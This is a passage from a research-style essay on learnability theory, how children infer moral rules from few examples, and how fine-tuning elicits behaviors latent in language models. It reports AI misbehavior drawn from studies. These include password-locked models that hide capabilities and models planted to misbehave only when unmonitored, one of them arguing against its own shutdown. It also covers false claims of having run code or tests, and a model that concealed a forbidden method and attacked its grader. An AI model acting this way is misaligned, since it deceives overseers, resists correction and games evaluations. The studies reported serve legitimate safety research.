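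Indirect negative evidence does not help in Gold's setting. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children might predict what adults will say and treat a failed prediction as a sign that their rule is wrong. Johnson replies that the theorem covers learners who do this too. The adversary can hold back any phrase for an arbitrarily long time, so its absence carries no information.

### What the theorem does not show

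Many cognitive scientists have read the theorem as support for innate grammar. They argue that if children could consider any language at all, the possibilities would include a chain like the one above, and no child could learn to speak. Since children do learn, something must limit the languages they consider, and that limit is presumably innate.

Johnson objects that the argument changes the meaning of "learn" partway through. A child learns a language if ordinary conversation leaves her with roughly the language around her by about the age of five. Gold required the learner to reach exactly the right language, with no deadline, under every possible order of sentences. That includes orders in which an adult repeats "very good" for years, which nobody expects a child to cope with. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic,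 which causes no trouble for people who make calculators.

Requiring a learner to succeed under the worst-case order is strict, as adding a deadline shows. Johnson cites an estimate that a child needs about 4.28 million sentences to acquire a language. If a learner had to identify the language by that point under every possible order, it could not reliably distinguish two languages that have even one sentence in common, because the adversary could repeat that sentence 4.28 million times.

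The difficulty in Gold's theorem comes entirely from how the languages in the class are related. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon and others have taken the theorem to be about complicated grammar, but the phrases with "very" are extremely simple. A learner can trivially learn any single language in Gold's sense, however intricate, by always guessing it, and infinitely many languages are easy to tell apart if no two of them share a sentence. A learner can also cope with two nested languages, or even the whole endless chain, by always guessing the smallest language that fits. Adding *L*∞ to the chain makes the class unlearnable. The theorem doesn't imply anything about whether the limits on a learner's guesses are inborn.

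It does show that no bias lets a learner succeed on every set of rules. Some sets contain an endless chain, in which each rule covers everything the previous one does and more, along with a rule that combines the whole chain. If the examples are all positive and can come in any order, every learner fails on at least one rule in such a set, whatever its strategy or memory. A preference for simple or broad rules only changes which rules it fails on.

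### How many examples a rule needs

*Formal Learning Theory Kernel* contrasts Gold's adversary, who chooses the learner's examples, with the later approach of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, where the examples are drawn at random. PAC learning allows the learner to be slightly wrong, and to fail altogether on a small fraction of unlucky samples. With these allowances, a short calculation gives the number of examples needed to learn a rule.

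Suppose that the learner gives each possible rule *h* a weight *P*(*h*) before seeing any data, and that the weights add up to at most 1. The examples are independent random draws from a fixed source, and each comes with its correct answer. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of what the source produces. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and it fits *m* examples with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than *e*^(−ε*m*). This is at most δ*P*(*h*) whenever

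$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Because the weights add up to at most 1, the chance that any bad rule fits as many examples as the formula demands of it is at most δ. So a rule that does fit that many is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases from the source, except in a fraction δ of unlucky samples. With ε and δ both set to 0.05, the formula gives these numbers:

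| Weight of the rule before training | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 74 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 199 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1,447 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 13,900 |

A weight of 2⁻¹⁰ suits a rule the learner can single out with ten yes/no choices. Each further choice halves the weight and requires about 14 more examples. A thousand examples are enough for any rule with a weight of at least 2⁻⁶⁷. The same rule can have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ for one learner and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for another, so the number of examples needed depends heavily on what the learner starts with.

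The bound holds even if the weights are poorly chosen, but the learner then needs more examples before the guarantee covers the right rule. A learner may well do better in practice than the bound guarantees.

Its main limitation is that it covers only questions from the same source as the training questions. Suppose that the grader in the invented example of the truth and approval rules is mistaken about one training question in 500. A model that has learned to say what the grader approves is then wrong on only 0.2% of such questions, well inside the 5% allowed. If users later ask about a subject on which the grader is wrong half the time, the guarantee doesn't apply to the model's answers. More training questions from the old source would tighten the guarantee for that source but wouldn't extend it to the new subject. Even on the old source, the guarantee limits how often a rule fails but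 not how badly, so the errors could all fall on the questions that matter most.

### The size principle

The bound applies only when the examples come with correct answers. Under a stronger assumption about where examples come from, positive examples alone can also be evidence for the narrower of two nested rules. In Gold's setting, a learner could guess the narrower rule until an example fell outside it, but examples that fit both rules never made the narrower one more likely.

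Imagine a kitchen with 100 items of food, ten of which contain nuts. A small child hears "not that one" about three items, and all three contain nuts. Either everything in the kitchen is off limits or only the nuts are. Both rules fit. But if a parent picks forbidden items at random to warn about, each item with nuts has a chance of 1/10 of being picked under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the wide one. After *n* such warnings *D*,

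$$\frac{P(\text{narrow}\mid D)}{P(\text{wide}\mid D)}=\left(\frac{1/10}{1/100}\right)^{n}\times\frac{P(\text{narrow})}{P(\text{wide})}=10^{n}\times\frac{P(\text{narrow})}{P(\text{wide})}$$

A child who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the narrow rule would consider the two rules equally likely after three warnings, and would favor the narrow rule by 100 to 1 after five. If the wide rule were true, the child would soon find out, because nine in ten warnings would concern something without nuts.

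Psychologists call this the size principle. Among rules that fit the examples, each new example favors the one that covers the fewest cases. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) gives the example of a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, never getting more than five. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one. Children seem to reason similarly about words. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which three- and four-year-olds applied a new word to dogs in general after hearing it for one Dalmatian, but only to Dalmatians after hearing it for three.

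The inference depends on how the examples came about. In a comment on her own post, Lopez says that learners expect examples to be random and representative. Suppose instead that the parent comments only on what the child reaches for, and the child reaches only for peanut butter and things like it. Then three warnings about nuts are just as likely under the wide rule as under the narrow one, and the factor per warning falls from 10 to 1. The factor was also 1 for the truth and approval rules, where the developer chose the questions without regard to which rule the model would learn.

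Curated training data mostly fails to meet the assumption, because curators choose topics for reasons that have little to do with where a behavior should apply. Most of the fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 Think deal with mathematics, science or code, but Ai2 presumably wanted the model to be accurate on other topics too. A learner that applied the size principle to such a set would mistake the curator's choice of topics for a limit on the rule. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to box its answers to mathematics problems, and it rarely boxed anything else. That is consistent with the same mistake, but the training may simply have left the model's behavior elsewhere unchanged. Near-duplicates are also a problem, because the exponent *n* counts independent draws, and sixteen solutions to one mathematics problem are closer to one draw than to sixteen.

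The situation is different again when a teacher picks examples to be informative. *Unspoken Rules* describes experiments on what people assume about actions that no rule mentions. Those who had learned prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, and those who had learned permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. People who had learned one rule of each kind tended to assume that the rest was allowed. A list of prohibitions doesn't establish whether other actions are allowed, but people seem to fill that gap by asking why a teacher would have mentioned only those rules.

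### Is moral instruction too thin?

The philosopher Susan Dwyer and the legal scholar John Mikhail have extended the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument from grammar to morality. Their standard evidence comes from stories about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people judge that a bystander may pull a switch to send the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person, but may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body.

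The same number of people die in both cases. One difference is that the man on the footbridge dies as a means of saving the five, while the death on the sidetrack is a side effect, since the switch would save the five even if the sidetrack were empty. Philosophers call the principle behind this distinction the doctrine of double effect. In Lopez's summary, Mikhail argues that judging in line with this doctrine requires keeping track of ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery, and that an inborn moral faculty would explain this skill better than instruction, which is an implausible source.

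In *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman defend the same program with a survey of about 300 people, mostly from English-speaking Western countries. In 17 of 18 pairs of dilemmas, the answers followed one of three principles: harm by action is worse than harm by omission, intended harm is worse than foreseen harm, and harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. When asked to justify their judgments, 80% of participants identified the difference between action and omission, but only 30% identified the difference between intended and foreseen harm. If most adults can't state the second distinction, they can hardly explain it to their children.

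*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations between parents and young children, which found that explicit moral instruction is rare and usually takes the form of "no!" or "don't!"

All this makes explicit teaching an unlikely source of the distinction, but it doesn't rule out learning by example. Hauser and colleagues hold that people use general abilities to represent actions, intentions and causes, and that only the principles for combining these into a judgment are specific to morality. They say that nobody can yet tell whether the three principles in their survey are specific to morality.

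### Nichols's answer

The philosopher Shaun Nichols accepts that children get little evidence about moral rules but argues that it is enough. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, propose that children use the size principle to read rules narrowly. A rule against causing a harm covers fewer cases than a rule against both causing it and letting it happen. If every scolding a child hears is about something that somebody did, each one adds support for the narrower rule. Lopez, who worked on the paper, gives the example of a child who gets a harsher scolding for taking a playmate's cookie than for not sharing his own.

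Nichols explains the distinction between means and side effects in the same way. A pupil who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion intends the tears, while a pupil who sets off the fire alarm may merely foresee them. As May explains the argument, intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so examples of intended harm favor the narrower rule, which forbids only those. Nichols's account in *Rational rules* relies throughout on general-purpose learning, with no machinery specific to morality.

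*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the 2016 paper, describes the experiments. Participants saw examples in which somebody broke an unstated rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent an outcome. They extended it to such omissions only when the examples included some.

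Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants inferred from a single violation that the rule covered only actions. That is quicker than the size principle alone would suggest, unless the wider rule covers vastly more cases, because one example multiplies the odds only once. Participants seem instead to have already had a bias toward act-based rules.

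Ayars and Nichols agree that there is a bias but argue that people learn it from other rules. Most rules people encounter concern actions, so people expect a new rule to concern actions too. Philosophers call such an expectation about a whole family of rules an overhypothesis. In one study, participants learned either three rules that forbade only causing an outcome or three that also forbade allowing it. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In another study, learning three such rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In a third, participants who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

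These results show that adults' expectations about rules can shift after a few examples. They are good evidence that the bias need not be a fixed inborn setting. They don't show where the bias came from, since experience could also change an inborn bias.

The sampling assumption also has a problem. Adults may comment on actions mainly because actions are easy to see. A father notices when his son hits someone, but is much less likely to notice when his son stands by while another child does the hitting. If so, the shortage of scoldings for omissions reflects what adults notice, and is weak evidence that omissions are allowed. Nichols can still say that children draw this inference, but it becomes harder to call it rational.

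### The island of the Hibbles and the Glerks

Partington and colleagues quantitatively tested the size principle on how people infer whom a rule covers. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon wearers, all from one group, were each labeled as breaking a rule, and decided whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The researchers then repeated the procedure with hats.

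The group that supplied the four violations made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the island's population. In a further condition, it was the only group. If the rule applied to everybody, it would be very unlikely for all four violations to come from a small minority, but not from a large majority. The study also tested 120 children aged five to eight, but only on the 20% and 80% versions. The table shows how often participants applied the rule to the other group, alongside the predictions for an ideal learner with no initial preference between the narrow and wide rules.

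| Size of the group with the violations | Ideal learner | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | – |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Group size affected adults' judgments in the predicted direction, but adults extended the rule far more often than the ideal learner did. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias toward rules that apply to everyone. They also point out that a learner needs some such bias. If all conceivable rules started out equally likely, the size principle would favor the rule that covers only the examples already seen, and the learner would never generalize.

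But a fixed bias doesn't fully account for the adults' answers. Four violations from a fifth of the population favor the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. To end up at 28%, an ideal learner would have to start with odds of about 240 to 1 in favor of the wide rule. The starting odds would be about 10 to 1 for the middle row of the table and about 2 to 1 for the last, so no single bias fits all three. The percentages average over many people, some of whom may have been guessing, so individuals could still be following the principle. As a group, though, the adults responded to the evidence much less than the formula requires. In a thesis, Fu agrees with Nichols that moral cognition is not innate but argues that people are not Bayesian learners of the sort he describes.

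The children's results are more awkward for Nichols because his theory is about how children learn. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to everyone in 24% of trials when the violations came from the small group and in 55% when they came from the large one. For five- and six-year-olds the figures were 62% and 58%, so group size made no clear difference. The younger children's answers did vary with group size when they stated the rule in their own words. Still, five-year-olds apparently don't use the size principle reliably for rules, even though children can use it for Dalmatians at three or four.

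### What the examples leave to the learner

Mikhail replies to Nichols that the rules in these experiments are far too crude. Every normal child, he argues, acquires prohibitions of murder, assault, theft and fraud, along with justifications and excuses such as self-defense, duress and honest mistake. Children also acquire a duty to rescue and a ban on unreasonable risks, which require comparing what a person did with what she could have done instead. Learning that ribbons are off limits to Glerks is much simpler. Mikhail adds that nativists claimed only that learning such rules by statistics was improbable given the facts of child development, not that it was logically impossible. Showing that it could happen therefore does not refute their position.

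He also objects that Nichols takes the concepts for granted. A learner uses the size principle to compare rules it can already formulate. A child who weighs "don't harm people as a means" against "don't knowingly harm people" must already have the concepts of an agent, an intention and a cause, and must see that the two rules are nested. Nichols concedes that his theory doesn't explain where these concepts come from.

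Suppose a child starts with the rule about means as one of two equally plausible candidates, giving it a weight of 1/2. By the prior-weighted bound, 74 examples with correct answers are then enough at the 5% level. If she has to assemble the rule from simpler concepts and it starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound rises to 1,447. The weights are invented, but they show that a few examples can be enough because of what the learner had before seeing any. The formula is the same whether she was born with that advantage or got it from years of watching people act on purpose.

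So Nichols argues convincingly that a few positive examples can settle how far a rule extends, but his opponents have good grounds to say that he has not explained moral learning as a whole. Neither side has shown that a few examples can teach a learner a moral distinction she could not already draw.

Narrow reading can also mislead a learner. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. A learner who saw only examples of deliberate actions would conclude that the rules don't cover these, and would need examples of neglect to learn otherwise. May also doubts that adults change their moral views mainly by collecting examples. He suggests that many Americans came to accept gay people after a friend or relative came out, because they could not consistently love that person and reject other gay people.

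*Learning social rules* raises the related objection that moral rules have purposes. Narrow reading makes sense for an arbitrary rule about ribbons, but a learner can ask what a moral rule is for, then extend it to cases where it would serve that purpose or drop it where it would not. A child who has only learned which ten items in the kitchen are off limits has no reason to avoid a cake that a guest brings, but if she knows that her brother is allergic to nuts, she will ask what is in the cake before she gives him a slice.

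## The argument applied to post-training, and what "latent" means

The girl who asks about the cake uses knowledge that no list of forbidden foods contains. A fine-tuned language model often seems to do something similar. After training on a thousand examples about topics such as packing lists and tides, it answers politely and accurately on subjects that none of them covered. Some researchers conclude that the model had already learned most of what it needed during pretraining. This is a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, though they seldom call it one.

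### The argument in five steps

Nobody seems to have spelled out the argument in full for post-training. The steps below are a reconstruction, modeled on the list that Yang and colleagues give for grammar:

1. A small fine-tuning set fits the intended rule and many rival rules.
2. The fine-tuned model follows the intended rule in new situations, including some where the rivals would lead to different behavior.
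3. The examples can't have made that choice, because they fit the rivals equally well.
4. So an inductive bias that was in place before the first example made it.
5. Most of that bias came from pretraining.

Step 1 is true of the twenty dialogues, which fitted both truth and approval. It fails to the extent that a fine-tuning set includes diagnostic examples, and a carefully chosen set of a thousand examples may well include some. The argument then covers only the rivals that those examples do not rule out.

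Step 4 follows from the first three, as it did for children. Step 5 is an extra claim, because the bias could also come from the network's design or the training algorithm. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* supports it with an analogy to a market where traders with different ways of predicting bet against each other. At first the market favors simple predictions. By the end of pretraining, traders with complex behavior hold much of the money, and post-training mostly moves cash among traders who are already rich. The post expresses doubt that this will keep superintelligent AI safe, so some skeptics also accept step 5.

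A more direct test is to change the pretraining and see whether the difference survives post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI in the pretraining data affected how well models behaved, and that post-training weakened this effect without removing it.

### Where the parallel with children fails

Nativists say that a child's *whole* input is too thin, whereas a language model's input is thin only in the last stage of training. Olmo 3's base model had already trained on millions of requests with answers, so a behavior that seems to go beyond the fine-tuning examples may repeat something from an earlier stage. Saying that a behavior was present before fine-tuning is therefore a much weaker claim than saying it is innate. Developers can also change what a model learns before fine-tuning by changing the documents it trains on, but nobody can rerun human evolution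 to change what children are born with.

Developers can also supply corrections. A child may never hear that a rule letting any auxiliary move is wrong, but a developer can pair a good answer with a bad one, or write an example that distinguishes the intended rule from any rival they think of. This helps only with errors the developer can recognize.

The biggest difference is in step 2. Children are almost certain to learn their language, partly because a language that children regularly got wrong would change into whatever they learned instead. Honesty has not changed in this way to fit what language models learn easily. The developer chooses it as the training target, and the model may fail to learn it.

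So step 2 needs to be tested separately for each behavior. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to box its mathematics answers, and it boxed few of its other answers, so step 2 was false for that model if the intended rule was "always box." A proper test also needs situations in which the rules give different results. Crain and Nakayama created such situations for children by having them ask Jabba questions.

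### Three grades of latency

A *latent* behavior is one that a pretrained model can be brought to show reliably with little added information. Fine-tuning *elicits* a behavior that was latent and *instills* one that was not. But researchers use "latent" for at least three different conditions, which call for different amounts of training:

- **Represented:** the model's internal activity distinguishes the relevant cases, such as true and false statements.
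- **Available:** the model can act on the distinction when someone asks it to.
- **Default:** the model acts on the distinction without being asked.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) describes a clear case of the represented grade. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, to detect three properties of a user's request, including whether carrying it out would change something in the outside world. On 920 test requests to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes got all three properties right 94% of the time, before the model began its reply. The information was therefore present in a form that a simple classifier could use, although a probe can't show that the model itself uses it.

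*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives informal definitions that fit the other two grades. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself, would make it do so. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French like a professional, but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. "Available" corresponds to possessing a capability, and "default" to exhibiting it under ordinary prompts.

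The grades usually build on one another, but default behavior can also come from a shortcut. The 5-gram model on POSH-Bench did better than chance on questions even though it couldn't represent a long clause. A model can also represent one distinction but generalize by a different one.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company wants its model to end every reply with a code of eight random letters. A single training example may be enough, which makes the behavior look latent, but only the ability to copy eight letters was latent, not the code itself. Before training, the model didn't favor this code over the other 209 billion or so possibilities, so the example had to supply all of it, about 38 bits. A learner with no pretraining would need the same 38 bits for the code.

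This case suggests a refinement, which is to compare how much information the model needs with how much a learner without its pretraining would need. For honesty, the difference could be very large, because a learner that had never read human text would first have to learn the concepts of a statement, a belief and a listener.

Suppose a shop allows returns within 30 days until March 1, 2027, and within 14 days from then on. All the training dialogues take place before the change. A capable model can already follow a policy that changes on a set date if the prompt states it. But the dialogues also fit "always 30 days," so the model will presumably keep saying 30 after the change. More dialogues from before that date won't help, but one from after it would. The same problem is more worrying when the condition is "until nobody is checking," because developers may have no examples from when nobody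 is checking.

The last case is a model that can define a white lie and find the misleading sentence in a landlord's letter, but tells a user that it has run tests it never ran. This model at least represents honesty. Whether honesty is also available depends on whether the false reports stop when the user asks for the plain truth. Someone has to check this against a log of the tests, because the model's own assurance can't settle it. If the reports do become accurate on request, a small fine-tuning set might make accuracy the default. But if every training example comes from a task where the grader had the log, the examples also fit a rule of being accurate when there is a log.

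### Hiding an ability and recovering it

In ordinary models, nobody has an independent record of which abilities are latent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can perform identically before fine-tuning, and that both can improve with more data. Researchers have therefore planted abilities or behaviors in models and measured how easily training brings them out.

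Greenblatt and colleagues did this in 2024 with *password-locked* models. They trained a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one otherwise. Without the password, the locked seven-billion-parameter model wrote code about as badly as a one-billion-parameter model, although it could do far better. They then fine-tuned it on good answers, without using the password.

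For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a whole written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorize. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised performance above Llama's own level but not to the level the password unlocked, however many demonstrations the researchers used.

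Training on demonstrations from an easily recognizable subset of the problems also restored performance on other problems, and training on one locked ability could restore others, even some locked with different passwords. The demonstrations were consistent with both a narrow rule ("do well on this task") and a broad one ("stop imitating the weak model"), and the model often followed the broad one. In the experiment with boxed answers, the model had followed the narrow rule.

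Donoway and colleagues explain how one example can be enough by describing a learner choosing among many rules. Suppose it considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" as the answer to a question. The answer "yes" then carries ten bits of information and settles the choice, while "no" would carry almost none. On average, a yes/no answer can't carry more than one bit. But if pretraining has already reduced the plausible rules to a handful, the learner needs very little information to choose among them. For example, "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4" or with "a simple addition problem," and one example shows which kind of answer the developer wants.

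To measure such information in practice, they define *excess description length*, or EDL. The cost of an answer in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so an answer with a probability of 1/8 costs three bits. Then

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L\right)$$

where ℓ₍i₎ is the cost of the *i*-th training answer just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the average cost of a new answer for the finished model. If four training answers cost 40, 12, 10 and 10 bits in turn, and the finished model needs 10 for a new one, the model has absorbed 30 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 32 bits of reusable information. If the labels are random, the expected EDL is zero, because nothing the model memorizes helps with new cases.

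*Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to several families of models, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in one example produced a large share of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Models also learn the *format* of an answer very quickly, which can look like eliciting a hidden skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

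Another way to tell eliciting from teaching is to limit how many parameters training can change. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closes 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. That is hardly enough room for a new skill, so the pretrained model must have supplied most of the improvement, although some of the gap may have been in output format rather than skill. We can infer little from this about how many *examples* a model needs, because a run that changes few parameters can still use a lot of data.

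### From hidden abilities to hidden behaviors

A tendency to flatter or deceive differs from an ability to write code. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied tendencies by training five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the standing instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies. One ignored flaws in a user's reasoning, for example, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a control model that behaved well throughout. Ten attacks designed to expose hidden behavior, such as writing the first words of the model's reply for it, drew misbehavior from the five models and their controls at indistinguishable rates.

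The researchers then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 blatant examples of the relevant misbehavior, with no mention of missing oversight. When training could change only 5% of the trainable parameters, each planted model learned its own behavior faster than its control did. Training all the parameters closed the gap, because the controls learned the behavior too.

When Kane and colleagues trained each planted model on all five kinds of misbehavior at the 5% setting, four models recovered nearly all of their own behavior, but the one with planted laziness recovered little of its own. They suspect the format was the cause, since laziness meant skipping items in a list, while the other behaviors appeared in ordinary prose. For seven models that other researchers had built, 200 examples on a merely related topic were enough to tell the planted models from the original.

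They also tried behaviors that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, the false claims reached 64% of the level that full training produced, while the other two behaviors stayed at zero.

The controls make these results informative. When all parameters were trained, 450 examples produced the misbehavior whether or not anyone had planted it, so an auditor without a control might have concluded that it was latent in all ten models. A model that learns a behavior faster than a similar model lacking it therefore provides much better evidence that the behavior was latent than one that merely learns it from a few hundred examples, which is weak evidence.

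Failure to recover an ability is also ambiguous. The demonstrations may be poor, or the format may interfere, as it perhaps did with laziness. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because someone may still find a prompt that elicits it.

Planted abilities may also be unusually easy to recover. Password-locking trains a model to have two ways of behaving and a switch between them, and narrow fine-tuning tends to leave strong traces in a network. Abilities that arise in pretraining may have no such switch. Greenblatt and colleagues partly addressed this by locking some models from the start of their training, with broadly similar results. Even so, recovering a locked coding skill, which a program can test, doesn't show whether a few examples can bring out a motive that holds when nobody tests for it.

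### Does human text supply values?

The five steps imply that pretraining biased the model, but not what the bias favors. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* gives the hopeful answer. People write about promises, excuses and accusations, and a model has to learn how these work to predict what comes next. Pretraining therefore leaves it with a "normative prior," a rough sense of what people do and what they consider reasonable. On this view, post-training selects from norms that the model has already learned.

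The essay cites a comparison of base and post-trained models on thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with repeated rounds, the base models predicted people's decisions better by nearly ten to one. This is good evidence that base models represent how people treat one another, including how they retaliate, but not that the models prefer the cooperative behavior.

The Cosmos Institute essay concedes that knowing what helpfulness looks like doesn't make it the default, and that being able to play both a saint and a villain doesn't make an actor a saint. It also names findings that would refute its view, such as base models becoming no more or less human-like as the prompt changes. But a model could pass that test just by representing norms, so passing wouldn't show that it follows them by default.

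Anthropic has described a related idea, the persona selection model. Pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and an AI assistant is one such character, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. If so, a few examples could have a large effect, because each would be evidence about which character is speaking. In Qureshi's summary of an interview, the researcher Owain Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency in models works through such characters. Evans sees a possible exception in reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its scoring. That may come from a drive to maximize reward that is not fully part of the assistant character.

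Both sides can cite the misbehavior that Anthropic documented in Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In rare cases, the model reached an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. In another case, it attacked the model that was grading its work. Cosmos Institute compares this to a desperate professional cutting corners. The comparison is fair, and human-like motives can be bad, but a rule of seeking the grader's approval would predict the same behavior.

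The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself on this subject, gives weight to both possibilities. Evolution could not make early animals care about reproductive fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Language models do have human concepts such as goodness, so training can in principle give them motives based on those concepts. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that the resulting motives will be strange. He argues that strangeness alone doesn't imply disaster, since an image classifier can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still classify most new pictures correctly. The danger depends on whether the odd behavior occurs in situations where a model could do great harm.

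Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that training on human text makes human concepts more salient to an AI, but they deny that an AI which has learned facts about the word "kindness" will therefore pursue kindness in the sense people intend. In their view, a tangle of internal forces drives its behavior, and they point to chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic. That example shows that a model's default can differ from what its developers wanted, but not how far the default would drift in a more capable system, which is the part of their case that matters most.

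Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, considers today's language models basically fine, mainly because they imitate people. But he expects the influence of reinforcement learning to grow and that of imitation to shrink. He also doubts that learners will find the intended rule simpler than its rivals. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes, and Byrnes thinks a system trained by reward would learn the rule about getting caught first, because getting caught has immediate consequences.

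A reader of his post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggests an optimist's reply, that reinforcement learning on top of human imitation might produce systems that plan ruthlessly well but pursue human-like goals. Olmo 3's safety score improved during longer reinforcement learning, but this fits the reply only loosely. A model that merely avoided getting caught could have earned the same score, because it would have no reason to misbehave on a graded test.

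## How much information a small fine-tuning set adds

Byrnes and the optimists disagree about what a model will do after much more training. A narrower question, which can be answered with numbers, is how much fine-tuning adds to what a base model already contains. Researchers have argued about this since 2023, mostly under the name "superficial alignment hypothesis."

### A thousand examples, then three

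In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users." A base model can continue a textbook, a forum argument or a helpful expert's reply, and on this view fine-tuning mainly selects the expert's reply. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

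The researchers tried this on LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. Their training set had 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from websites: answers from Stack Exchange, how-to articles from wikiHow and stories from a writing forum on Reddit. They wrote another 200 themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant and took the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. They kept the style of the answers uniform but varied the prompts.

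Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answers to Alpaca 65B's more often than the reverse, although Alpaca 65B was fine-tuned from the same base model on 52 times as many examples. They judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. LIMA also handled requests unlike those in its training set. In a sample of 20 such requests, 45% of its answers were excellent and 20% failed, compared with 50% and 12% in a general sample.

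According to *MetaAI*, a critical forum post from 2023, the workers preferred LIMA's answer in 18% of cases and GPT-4's in 57%, and saw no significant difference in the rest. The post also criticized Zhou and colleagues for running no standard benchmarks. A reader replied that human ratings are often better than badly built benchmarks, and that GPT-4 was very hard to beat at the time. Both points are fair, but workers comparing two answers notice tone and layout at once and may miss an arithmetic error.

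A later experiment supported the complaint. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their answers under the instructions from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases. On questions that require combining two facts, however, GPT-4o favored the copy that was more often right.

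*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tests URIAL, a method that uses no fine-tuning. URIAL puts a general instruction and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all, before the user's request. Two OpenAI models graded the answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and safety. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of its official chat version. The smaller Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, 4.47 in its chat version and only 2.90 with a bare template.

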